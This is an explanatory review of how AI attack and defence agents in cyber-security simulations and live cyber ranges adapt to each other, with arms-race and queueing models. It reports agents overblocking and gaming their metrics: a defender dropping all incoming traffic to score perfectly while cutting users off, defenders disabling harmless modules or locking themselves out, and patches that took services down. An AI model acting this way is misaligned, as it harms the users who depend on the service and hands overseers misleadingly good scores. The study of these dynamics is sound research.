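| Defence agent patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
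| It patched one and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |
| Attack agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |

The defence agents did significantly better than the attack agents when they only had to patch vulnerabilities. When they also had to keep the service running, their success rate fell by more than half, and the difference between defence and attack was no longer significant. The rate fell to 15.2% when they also had to keep every attacker out. Balassone and colleagues report that defence agents often changed settings that were not vulnerable, including those for remote login, and lost availability points as a result.

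In one match, both teams patched a vulnerability and neither attacker got in, yet the teams finished with 0 and 50 of the 200 availability points. In ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, the teams had equal attack points, so the team that had kept more of its own service running won.

Patching was probably not the only cause of lost availability, since 7 of the 21 teams that patched nothing also lost some, compared with 14 of the 25 that patched something. The sample is small, the matches were short, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the model is well behind current ones. Still, people have made the same basic mistake, taking down real services with rushed patches. The agents seem to have broken services because they did not understand the machines well enough. They did not learn the mistake from a badly designed reward, since they followed written instructions and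 the platform deducted points for downtime.

### Defenders that kept the service running

A defence agent may limit its restores even when its reward doesn't penalise them. Bates and colleagues trained some CAGE 2 defenders on a sparse reward of +1 for each step on which the attacker had got no further than the user subnet and no machines were compromised, with no penalty for restores. These agents restored machines more sparingly than agents trained on the standard penalties, and they concentrated on workstations. The attacker gained administrator access on enterprise hosts 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the standard reward.

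One likely reason is that CAGE 2 gives the defender no way to switch a machine off. The attacker can retake a restored machine, and each restore takes a turn that the defender could have used for something better, such as a decoy. The result was worse in at least one way, because the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, up from 0.03.

The convoy project rewards its defenders for what the trucks achieve. It is part of Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, a research programme funded by the UK Ministry of Defence. A person drives the lead truck and the next one follows automatically. The attacker takes over an electronic module and sends false GPS positions to divert the convoy. Each truck adds to the defenders' reward as follows:

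| Arrival | With cargo | Without cargo |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 5 | 2 |
| Late | 4 | 2 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

A defence that makes a truck late but saves its cargo would earn 4. Doing nothing earns 5 if the alert is false and 2 if it is real and the cargo is lost, so the defence is worth using when the alert is more than one third likely to be right. This is the same as the restore threshold, but a drastic response now loses far more reward. A defence that stops the truck earns 0, which is less than the 2 points for arriving empty. The designers don't have to set a separate penalty for each defensive action, because anything that spoils the journey lowers the reward.

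In the simulations, defenders with a single agent got the truck to its destination on time and with its cargo in every run. Defenders with two agents, one to isolate the hijacked module and one to reset the navigation system, also succeeded in most cases. But when the attack came from one of the two GPS modules, the first agent isolated the distance sensor by mistake, and the truck's reward was 0.

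The agents learned pre-blocking because the reward does not penalise them for disabling a module if the truck can arrive without it. Even in the successful pair, the first agent isolated the truck's media module when there was no alert. Cheah and colleagues describe the current reward values as arbitrary, and plan to add a measure of system availability so that agents have a reason to keep as many functions as possible switched on. Their attacker follows a script, so it could not learn to provoke the defenders into stopping the truck.

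## When mutual adaptation runs away, cycles or settles

In the truck convoy, only the defenders learned. When both sides learn, every improvement by one agent changes what works best for the other. An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most against a fixed opponent, and two policies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. Learning agents may reach an equilibrium and stay there, or circle around it indefinitely. In runaway escalation, each side keeps increasing its activity in response to the other until it reaches an outside limit, such as the maximum traffic a server can handle.

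Three small models show how mutual adaptation can run away, cycle or settle. Their numbers are invented, but the models are simple enough that readers can change one assumption and see the effect.

### Two learners chasing each other

Suppose a company has two servers, A and B. The attacker chooses $y$, which is how far it tilts its effort towards A. The defender chooses $x$, which is how far it tilts its guard towards B. Negative numbers mean a tilt the other way, and zero means an even split. The attacker tries to maximise

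$$f(x,y) = xy$$

and the defender tries to minimise it. If the attacks go mostly to A while the guard is mostly on B, both numbers are positive and the attacker gains. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$.

Both agents learn by gradient steps, which means that each makes a small change in the direction that currently improves its own result fastest. With step size $s$, and both agents moving at once,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + s\,x_t$$

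Squaring these and adding them together gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+s^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ per step. At $s = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.005, so the distance doubles in about 140 steps. The agents also circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. The attacker moves to the unguarded server, the guard follows, the attacker moves back, and each swing is wider than the last.

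*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves this result, and *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the spiral grows for every positive step size. Smaller steps only slow the growth. At $s = 0.01$, the distance takes about 14,000 steps to double.

The agents can avoid the growing spiral by taking turns. Gidel and colleagues show that if the attacker waits for the defender's step before taking its own, the distance from equilibrium stays bounded but never shrinks to zero. At $s = 0.1$ it varies by only about 5% as the agents circle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves a similar result for a broad family of learning rules in continuous time. In a zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires both players to mix all their options, the players keep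 returning almost exactly to where they started.

A cost of activity can make the agents settle. Suppose a tilt costs the defender $0.05x^2$ and the attacker $0.05y^2$, which is a quadratic cost with weight 0.1. At $s = 0.1$, this cost pulls each agent 1% of the way back towards zero on every step, and the growth factor becomes

$$\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.995$$

The agents now spiral inward, and the distance halves in about 140 steps. But faster learning needs a larger cost to keep the spiral shrinking. At a step size of 0.2, the same cost is slightly too small, and the spiral grows again very slowly.

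Foresight can have the same effect as a cost. Gidel and colleagues also study learners that first work out where both sides would be after the next step, then choose their change as if they were already there. At $s = 0.1$, these learners follow the same equations as learners with the cost of 0.1.

This model has no limit on $x$ or $y$, but a real defender cannot put more than its whole guard on one server. Once the agents reach such a limit, the swings stop growing. The distance measures how unevenly the agents divide their efforts, and the total effort could stay the same as it grows. A growing spiral here therefore means that learning is unstable, but it need not produce extra traffic.

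### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, wrote a pair of equations for how two countries arm against each other. Here $x$ is attack traffic and $y$ is defence traffic, both in requests per second:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay - mx + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bx - ny + h$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how strongly each side reacts to the other. The numbers $m$ and $n$ set how strongly each side holds itself back, for example because activity uses up resources. The constants $g$ and $h$ are the push each side would have even if the other did nothing. The race settles if $mn$ is greater than $ab$ and runs away if it is smaller.

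Take $m = n = 1$ and $g = h = 100$, with time in minutes, and start both sides at zero. With $a = b = 0.5$, $mn$ is 1 and $ab$ is 0.25, so the race settles. Both sides send the same amount, and each equation reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 100 - 0.5x$$

Traffic levels off at 200 requests per second on each side, and is within 1% of that after ten minutes.

With $a = b = 1.5$, $ab$ is 2.25 and the equation becomes

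$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 100 + 0.5x$$

Each side now passes 300 requests per second in under two minutes and reaches about 29,500 after ten.

Because the condition depends on the product $ab$, one side can stop the runaway alone. If the attacker still reacts at 1.5 but the defender cuts its reaction to 0.1, the race settles at about 294 requests per second from the attacker and 129 from the defender. But a defender that hardly reacts may let more attacks through.

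Slow reactions can destabilise a race that would otherwise settle. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) let both sides act on old information, even about their own activity. Their formula gives a critical delay of about 63 seconds for the example that settles at 200. With a longer delay, traffic swings in growing waves, with attack high when defence is low and then the reverse. Software can react much faster than this, but if every reaction and restraint is also ten times stronger, the critical delay drops to about six seconds.

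Richardson thought people were guided by "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", so his equations give each side fixed reactions and no goals. A learning agent's reactions come from its training and can change. An attacker that gains nothing from extra traffic may learn to send less, so researchers have to train the two sides together to find $a$ and $b$.

The equations also let reactions grow without limit. If no reaction could add more than 150 requests per second per minute, the runaway example would stop at 250 on each side. Faria and Martynyuk put a ceiling on $g$ and $h$, which they interpret as hostility, and hope that "the human resource of hatred is finite". But their ceiling does not limit how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, so it cannot stop a runaway when $ab$ is greater than $mn$.

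### A server that both sides share

Now suppose that attack and defence traffic go to the same server as ordinary users' requests. In a simple queue, where requests arrive at random and the server handles them one at a time, the mean delay is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{load}}$$

This includes the wait and the time the server spends on the request. The result is standard, and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for software flaws waiting for a patch.

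The server can handle 1,000 requests per second, and users send 400. The attacker might scan for weaknesses while the defender runs security checks, each sending the same number of requests.

| Traffic from each side (requests per second) | Total load | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1.7 ms |
| 100 | 600 | 2.5 ms |
| 200 | 800 | 5 ms |
| 250 | 900 | 10 ms |
| 290 | 980 | 50 ms |
| 299 | 998 | 500 ms |
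| 300 | 1,000 | grows without limit |

An outage can happen without either side aiming for one. If only one side sent 300 requests per second, the delay would be 3.3 milliseconds and users would probably not notice. If both do, the server goes down, even though half of the extra traffic is meant to protect it.

Delay also rises sharply with little warning. An increase from 200 to 250 on each side adds 5 milliseconds, while an increase from 290 to 299 adds 450. An agent whose reward does not include delay has no reason to stop at 290.

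A race can therefore cause an outage even if it settles. With $a = b = 0.5$ in Richardson's equations, each side settles at 200 and the delay is 5 milliseconds. With $a = b = 0.7$, each side settles at 333, which is more than the server can handle. The server fails once both reactions reach about 0.67, well below the runaway threshold of 1. The defender that cut its reaction to 0.1 would keep the server up even against an attacker whose reaction is 1.5, with a delay of about 5.7 milliseconds.

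Real servers don't behave quite like this. They drop requests that have waited too long, and users may then retry, adding to the load. Operators can add capacity. Requests also differ greatly in how much work they cause. In WENDIGO, two queries in an hour were enough to ruin the service for everyone else. An attacker that waits for each answer before sending its next request slows down along with the server, which may stop the escalation just short of a complete outage.

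### What a runaway needs

Activity runs away in these models only if each side reacts strongly to the other and the penalty for activity is too small for restraint to outweigh those reactions. There must also be no saturation, meaning no point at which more activity becomes impossible or useless. The escalation can cause an outage only if both sides depend on the same limited resource. A runaway between agents on separate machines could waste a great deal of computing power without affecting any users.

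Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* that automated attack and defence could adapt within hours or even milliseconds instead of months, and that this might trigger a "coevolutionary explosion". But speed alone does not make a race run away. If every number in Richardson's equations is ten times larger, the race that settled at 200 still settles at 200, only ten times sooner. Speed matters more in a race that was already going to run away. With the same tenfold increase, each side in that race would pass 300 requests per second after 11 seconds, leaving people almost no time to step in.

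Strong reactions can also produce cycles or chaos. *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena* (Zheng, Lu and Xu, 2016) models a network of 2,000 machines where malware spreads from infected machines and a clean-up program spreads from secure ones. When the parameter for attack strength is 3, the network settles with 70% of machines secure. Above 3.8, the secure share rises and falls in a cycle, and above 5 it becomes chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different course later.

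Their example is weak evidence about real networks, though. Its attack has no strength when half the machines are infected but is strong when none are, which breaks their own rule that an attack must start from an infected machine. The same researchers found no such behaviour for ordinary filtering and malware detection. *Preventive and Reactive Cyber Defense Dynamics Is Globally Stable* (Zheng, Lu and Xu, 2016) proves that a model with these defences always settles at a single equilibrium.

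### Finite flaws

Attack and defence could settle if attackers run out of flaws to exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) that when both sides invest more, the extra spending tends to help the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. The defender benefits at high levels partly because a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, and once the defender has fixed nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to find.

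This depends on good repairs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) assumes that the defender fixes every reported flaw by the next round and never loses an earlier fix. The agents that Balassone and colleagues tested fell far short of this, since only 11 of 46 teams patched a flaw and kept their service fully available.

It also depends on the system staying the same. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes the pool of undiscovered flaws, $U$, with

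$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - d - \chi$$

where $\eta$ is the rate at which new flaws appear, $d$ is the rate at which people or programs discover them, and $\chi$ is the rate at which other changes remove them, such as retiring old software. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each month's search finds 10% of those that remain. If nobody adds new code, about 30 are left after a year. If new code adds five flaws a month and nothing else removes any, the pool settles at 50. Searching twice as hard reduces the pool to 25, but there are still five new discoveries every month, and attackers may get to some of them first.

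Cosandal and colleagues model a race between attackers exploiting a flaw and a defender patching it. In one version, each active attacker draws in others, while the defender has to discover the flaw and then work through a queue of patches. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare patching capacity.

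They show that an equal speed-up on both sides can break this condition. For example, suppose each attacker attracts others at a rate of 3 a week and attackers leave at a rate of 2, for a net growth rate of 1. The defender discovers flaws at a rate of 2 and can patch 5 a week while 3 new ones appear, which leaves a spare capacity of 2. Now AI triples the rates of attraction, discovery and patching, but attackers leave at the same rate as before. The attackers' growth rate rises to 7, discovery to 6 and spare capacity to 12. The average number of exploits now has no limit, because discovery is slower than the attackers' growth.

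Most flaws would still be exploited only a modest number of times. The average has no limit because a few flaws stay open unusually long, and the model has an endless supply of attackers to exploit them. In another version by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers lose interest over time, and the average stays finite.

Running out of flaws limits successful break-ins, but not necessarily traffic. An attacker has no way to detect that it has found the last flaw, so if its reward doesn't penalise scanning, it may keep scanning a fully patched server, and the defender may keep checking.

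### Costs

Costs can directly limit attack and defence activity. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender that each pay for the AI they use. Under certain conditions, the model has only one equilibrium, and the two sides reach it from any starting point if they adjust gradually.

In this model, the attacker's spending makes its attacks stronger and wears down the defence. Suppose a break-in succeeds 20% of the time with no AI on either side, and the defender's AI reduces this to about 6%. If the attacker then doubles the strength of its attacks, the chance rises to 11%. If its spending also halves the effect of the defender's AI, the chance rises to 17%. A stronger defence gives the attacker more to wear down, so defence spending can at first encourage attack spending. Once the defence is strong enough, the attacker starts to cut back.

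Where the race settles depends on how easily the attacker can wear down the defence. The attacker may stop using AI if this is hard, but if it is easy, both sides end up spending heavily in what Bono calls a "costly steady state". If the defence wears down very quickly, the race can have several equilibria. Agents that adjust in large steps may also overshoot, as the gradient learners did when their steps were too large relative to the cost.

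The defender in Bono's model loses reward for break-ins and for its own spending, but not for slow service. The model's costly steady state could therefore exceed the 300 requests per second that take down the shared server. To prevent this, the cost of activity would have to include the delay it causes users, or a fixed activity budget would have to stop both agents before they reach that rate.

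### Detection and the 2021 fixed-points paper

The risk of discovery can also restrain an attacker that needs the network to stay up. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. The attacker may lose the botnet if it causes noticeable disruption. They add that the defender worries less about infections while everything still works. Because both sides want the network to keep working, the contest is general-sum, meaning one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, and each side has a reason to hold back.

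Schroeder de Witt and colleagues looked for fixed points, where neither side has a reason to change further. In their experiments, a classifier tries to tell a botnet's messages from normal traffic while an attack agent learns to disguise them. In one test, the attacker could make only a few small changes to its messages. After the defender retrained the classifier once on the disguised messages, the same method of attack largely failed, so the two sides had reached a fixed point with no successful attacks.

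They doubt that it would last, because real attackers can easily make much larger changes. Another experiment used a classifier that did not retrain. An attack agent fooled it about 15% of the time with very small changes and 97% of the time with changes ten times larger. The argument is convincing for disguises, but it doesn't imply that traffic would grow, because an attacker can change what its messages look like without sending more of them.

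They then trained both sides together. The attacker earned a point for each message that fooled the classifier, and the defender earned a point for each message it classified correctly. To avoid "runaway feedback effects", they put successful disguises into a shared store, and the defender later trained on samples from it. The attacker soon learned to fool the defender reliably, but its reward then suddenly collapsed. The defender recovered for a while before its own reward dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there.

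The cause of the final drop is unclear, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that their setup of the defender's network made it unstable. The result doesn't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes, because the rewards stopped changing but both agents performed badly. The experiment also left out the agents' shared interest in a working network. The researchers say a reward for this would be easy to add, but they did not test whether it makes the agents hold back.

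They also looked for adaptation in data from Locked Shields, a large annual cyber defence exercise. Classifiers trained on one year's traffic did slightly worse on another year's. But normal traffic had also changed, so they could not attribute the difference to attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

Even if the two sides settle, the outcome may be bad for users. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that defenders may end up in "Whitelisting Hell", where they block everything except a few narrow types of traffic that change over time. Attackers would find it much harder to hide, but new applications and unusual legitimate requests might stop working. They did not test this hypothesis, but the pre-blocking agents in the truck convoy behaved similarly.

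### An arms race in capability

The most pessimistic of the recent models comes from two economists at the US Federal Reserve. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, devote their last chapter to an arms race between attackers and defenders that both use AI agents. They trace their approach back to Richardson, but they model each side's capability instead of its activity:

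$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(\mu e^{-\theta P} - \delta), \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \bar{\pi} - \xi a$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's capability and $P$ is the defender's stock of prevention, such as dangerous permissions it has removed. Capability grows at rate $\mu$ and decays at rate $\delta$, and prevention slows its growth by an amount that depends on $\theta$. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate $\bar{\pi}$, while the attacker finds new openings at rate $\xi a$.

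With the example values ($\mu = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\theta = 1$, $\bar{\pi} = 0.3$ and $\xi = 0.5$), the attacker's capability grows whenever prevention is below 1.61, and prevention falls whenever the attacker's capability is above 0.6. If both conditions hold at the start, the two changes reinforce each other and the race runs away. If the attacker's capability starts below 0.6 and prevention starts above 1.61, the attacker's capability falls to zero. Other starting points lead to one of these two outcomes, depending on which side of a dividing line they fall. The race can stay balanced only if it starts exactly on that line.

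This result depends heavily on the constant rate of prevention. Suppose instead that the defender adds an extra 0.5 units of prevention for each unit of the attacker's capability. This extra work cancels the attacker's new openings, and prevention grows steadily by 0.3 per unit of time. Starting from zero, it passes 1.61 after about 5.4 units of time. However capable the attacker was at the start, its capability peaks at 2.2 times its starting level and then declines, so there is no runaway. A defender may not be able to increase its efforts forever, but the attacker's capability has no ceiling in the model either. Capping that capability below 0.6 would also prevent the runaway.

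Nagaraj and Lee also argue that detection gets ever more expensive compared with prevention. They assume the defender must expand detection in proportion to the attacker's capability. In their example, detection costs 5 over the long run if the attacker does not improve, and 50 if its capability grows at a rate of 0.09. Removing a dangerous action costs 2 in either case. But they keep the price per unit of detection fixed. If that price fell as fast as the attacker improved, which is possible if AI helps both sides, detection would still cost 5.

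They acknowledge that neither side in the capability race makes any choices and that their numbers are only illustrative. They also show that the advantage of partial prevention over detection grows without limit only if better attackers find no new openings. Their simulations confirm that they solved the equations correctly, but not that real attackers and defenders behave this way.

Runaway capability also does not necessarily cause runaway traffic. A highly capable attacker might need only a few requests to get in, which would put almost no load on the server. Nagaraj and Lee focus mainly on rare attacks that do irreversible damage. Their model gives a reason to remove dangerous permissions early, but it does not predict that two busy agents will overload the system they share.

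## What happens when attackers and defenders are trained against each other

Researchers can study how attack and defence agents react to each other by co-training them, which means training them against each other, at the same time or in turns. The main experiments have mostly ended with one side stuck or far ahead, and sometimes in cycles. They show little sign of runaway escalation, but most gave the agents no way to increase their traffic, so it could hardly have occurred.

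### A defender that kept ending the game

In one early attempt, the defender caused so many outages that the attacker could not learn. CyberBattleSim, a simulated office network that Microsoft released in 2021, had an attacker that could learn but a defender that could not. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) added a defender that learns. This defender can reinstall a machine, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. The attacker earns points for taking over a network of ten machines, and the defender loses as many points as the attacker gains.

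Kunz and colleagues required the defender to keep at least 60% of the network available so that it couldn't just cut everything off. If it broke this limit, it lost 5,000 points and the episode ended at once. The penalty was large compared with the attacker's earnings, which were only about 320 points in a full episode of 2,000 steps with no defender. A defender that acted at random typically broke the limit after 140 steps.

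When Kunz and colleagues trained both agents together, the attacker ended up with only 6 points per episode. The same attacker also earned 6 points on a network with no defender, so its low score is not evidence that the defender did well. An attacker that picked its actions at random earned 61 points, even though its episodes lasted only 140 steps.

The attacker never learned to attack because, early in training, the defender kept breaking the availability limit, and each time the attacker had to start again. By the time the defender had learned to keep the network available, it could also keep the attacker out, and both agents stopped improving.

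Kunz and colleagues then kept the penalty but let the episode continue. The attacker now earned 96 points against its training partner and about 310 on an undefended network, close to the 320 of an attacker trained alone. (Another set of results in the same paper gives 118 for the undefended network, so it is unclear how fully the attacker recovered.)

The attacker could also get stuck when there was no defender. When it lost 1 point for every impossible action, it stopped trying to connect to new machines, because most such attempts are impossible, and scored 0. It scored 359 when impossible actions earned 0 points instead.

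Kunz and colleagues conclude that co-training produces better defenders, but the difference they measured could be due to chance. An attacker that had trained alone earned 321 points on an undefended network, 127 (±52) against a defender trained with a random attacker, and 99 (±23) against a co-trained defender. They also saw early signs of over-specialisation, where a defender did well against the kind of attacker it had trained with and poorly against another kind.

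In the tests after co-training, the defender's losses exactly matched the attacker's gains, so it never incurred the 5,000-point penalty. It had learned to keep availability above 60%. It could still keep up to 40% of the network down without losing points, because stopped services are penalised only below that threshold. The scores don't show how much of the network it kept down.

### Password guessing against rate limits

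A later experiment penalised the defender for each user it turned away. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) simulated brute-force attacks, which rely on making many attempts. The target has 10 to 15 ports (numbered entry points for different services), of which three to seven are vulnerable. A break-in takes at least 300 requests to one port from one internet address. The attacker can change its address to avoid a block, but doing so resets its request count to zero.

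The defender can limit requests from an address or to a port, set a trap, close a port or wait. It gains 100 points for each success, and loses 12 for limiting a port, 40 for closing one and 8 for each ordinary request it blocks. A port limit that stops an attack but also blocks 11 ordinary requests therefore gives the defender a net score of zero.

The rewards swung early in training, then settled with the defender far ahead. In the standard setting, the attacker rarely got in. The defender relied mainly on port limits and a few traps, and Shahid and colleagues report that it rarely blocked ordinary users. Without traps, the attacker succeeded more often, and the defender held it back with heavier rate limits at "higher collateral costs". The paper gives no figure for those costs, even though users were most likely to suffer in this setting.

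The reward values may explain much of the defender's lead. The attacker loses 0.25 points per exploit attempt. If every request counts as an attempt, 300 requests use up 75 of the 100 points that a break-in earns, and a trap takes away another 80. Shahid and colleagues also tried a threshold of 400 requests, at which the attempts would use up the whole reward. An attacker with so little to gain may learn to stop attacking, so its failure is weak evidence that defenders win such contests in general.

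Shahid and colleagues' game is not zero-sum, although they describe it that way, because the defender loses 40 points when it closes a port and the attacker gains nothing. As with restores in CAGE 2, both sides can lose at the same time.

### Double oracle

Agents can cycle if each trains only against the other's latest version. Suppose a company has three servers, worth 6, 3 and 1 points to an attacker. The defender can guard one of them, and the attacker scores only if it picks an unguarded one. If the defender guards the first server, the attacker's best response is to attack the second. The defender then guards the second, so the attacker switches to the first. The defender returns to the first, and the cycle repeats.

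The double oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping the old policies. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, set it out in three steps:

1. Each side keeps a list of policies. The algorithm solves the small game in which both sides can use only their lists. The solution is an equilibrium, usually a mixture that gives each policy a probability.
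2. Each side looks for its best response to the other's mixture, this time among all possible policies.
3. If a best response is new, the algorithm adds it to that side's list and returns to the first step. If neither side has found anything new, it stops.

In the three-server example, suppose both lists start with the first server only. The attacker's best response is to attack the second server, so that goes on its list. The defender's best response to this is to guard the second server, which goes on the defender's list. Now each list has two policies. If the defender guards the first server with probability $q$, the attacker expects $6(1-q)$ points from the first server and $3q$ from the second. These are equal when

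$$6(1-q) = 3q, \quad \text{that is, } q = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The attacker then expects 2 points from either server. The third server is always unguarded but worth only 1 point, so the attacker has no better option. Neither does the defender, so the algorithm stops. It has found the equilibrium of the whole game without adding the third server to a list. This matters in a real network, which has too many possible policies to list.

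The algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if the best responses are exact. Computing exact responses is infeasible for a large network, so researchers train a new agent against the opponent's mixture of strategies and treat it as an approximate best response. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues applied this method to cyber defence in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (2025). Training a new agent for every response takes a lot of computing, so they added extra rewards to speed up learning. They also extended the algorithm so that several learning methods can each propose a response in the same round.

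Miles, who worked on that study, had earlier published some results for the extended method in *AI vs. AI* (2024). *AI vs. AI* reports the defender's exploitability, which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current policies to the best response it can find. A lower number means the defender is harder to exploit.

| Cyber gym | Exploitability at the start | Exploitability at the end |
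|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The two gyms use different point scales, so values can be compared only within each row. Exploitability fell by 81% in PrimAITE. In CAGE 2, it fell below zero, which Miles describes as "red unable to win".

The −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the attacker's existing policies. It was therefore not a true best response, which could never do worse because the attacker could always keep using those policies. The defender had clearly become harder for that learning method to beat, but a stronger method might still find a weakness.

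These results come closest to showing convergence in the cyber gyms. But exploitability measures only how much an attacker could still gain, so a defender that constantly restored machines could also score well.

### Digital Red Queen

Keeping old opponents also reduces cycling when a language model writes the competing programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, typically 8,000 cells. Every warrior both attacks and defends, because it can overwrite any cell, including its opponents' code, and wins by making the others crash while it keeps running.

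The experiment starts with one warrior and then repeats a loop:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and edits existing ones.
2. The simulator runs each candidate in the same memory as the champions of earlier rounds and scores it.
3. The algorithm keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type, defined by how many threads (parallel processes) it starts and how much memory it uses. This keeps unusual approaches alive long enough to improve.
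4. At the end of the round, the best warrior becomes a champion, and the next round's candidates have to fight it too.

The score of warrior $i$ in a battle of $N$ warriors and $T$ time steps is

$$\text{Fitness}_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T} \cdot \frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it has crashed. At each step, the survivors share a fixed number of points. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and its opponent scores 0.5. Crashing the opponent is the only way to score more than 1 in such a duel, so the reward pays directly for denial of service.

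Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against one fixed opponent at a time, using 294 human-written warriors as opponents. Of these, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, because each had mostly learned to beat the opponent it trained against.

They then ran the full loop from 96 different starting points and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. Later champions beat or tied with more of these than earlier ones did, so the warriors became more general. One evolved warrior beat about 80% of the human ones.

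Kumar and colleagues also found cycles of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. The number of cycles fell by 77% when each round's candidates fought the last ten champions instead of only the latest one.

Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. The trend is weak, and at the rate Kumar and colleagues measured, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a single run, some slowing is inevitable because the newest champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition each round, falling from half in the second round to a tenth in the tenth. This doesn't explain why separate runs became more alike.

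The most successful warriors started many threads, since an opponent has to stop every thread to win. On a real server, programs that multiply like this could use up the processor and slow other programs down. This can't happen in Core War, because the simulated computer runs one instruction per warrior per step, however many threads the warrior has, so extra threads only divide the warrior's own time. However cunning the warriors become, they therefore can't increase the load on the shared machine.

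### Language-model agents on realistic networks

Core War has no users, and its programs run on an artificial machine. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran language-model attackers and defenders at the same time on networks of real software. A cyber range is a practice network for security exercises. Most ranges are static, with no defender responding to the attack, and they are becoming easy for current attack agents.

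Both sides could use ordinary security tools, type any command and act without waiting for a turn. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own hardware. No model's weights changed, so any adaptation happened within the task.

The first tests lasted an hour each. The attacker searched for flags, which are files planted on the machines to prove that it got in.

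| Network | Flags lost with no defender | Flags lost with one machine defended | Flags lost with every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine hardly helped on the larger network, because the attacker could get in through other machines with the same flaw. Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, whether one agent managed them all or each machine had its own.

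On the larger network, however, the defenders got this perfect result by setting every machine's firewall to drop incoming traffic by default. This stopped the attacker from capturing a flag, but it also made every server unreachable for everyone else. The defenders still scored 100% because success was measured by flags kept from the attacker. A badly designed reward can teach an agent to do this in a simulator, but these agents did it on real software without any such training.

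Some defenders also lock themselves out. In one of the single-machine tests, the agent blocked all traffic before adding an exception for itself, so neither it nor the attacker could reach the server.

Two longer exercises used 13 to 15 machines on professional ranges. The defender got full documentation, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start.

In the first exercise, the attacker took 11 machines in about four hours with no defender. Against a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6, it took 6 in about twelve hours. The defender had changed the passwords across the network but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which recorded the defender's commands. The attacker logged in, read the new passwords there and took over the domain, the central system of user accounts.

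With alias2-mini as the defender, the attacker again took 11 machines. Four hours in, alias2-mini turned off password logins on its own machine without first setting up another way in, and it could do nothing for the rest of the exercise.

In the second exercise, the attacker did not take over any machines, whichever model was defending. The defender on Claude Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and fully blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the block before the researchers stopped the exercise. The defender on the smaller model did much less, and the network's existing protections seem to have stopped the attacker instead.

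These contests ended in a win or a stalemate, with little sign that the two sides drove each other's traffic up. In the first exercise, the attacker made more than 6,000 login attempts, and the defender responded by blocking the attacker's address. A firewall rule adds almost no load, however many attempts it stops. In Richardson's terms, the defence reacted strongly but sent very little traffic of its own, which is one reason a fast defender need not contribute to runaway escalation.

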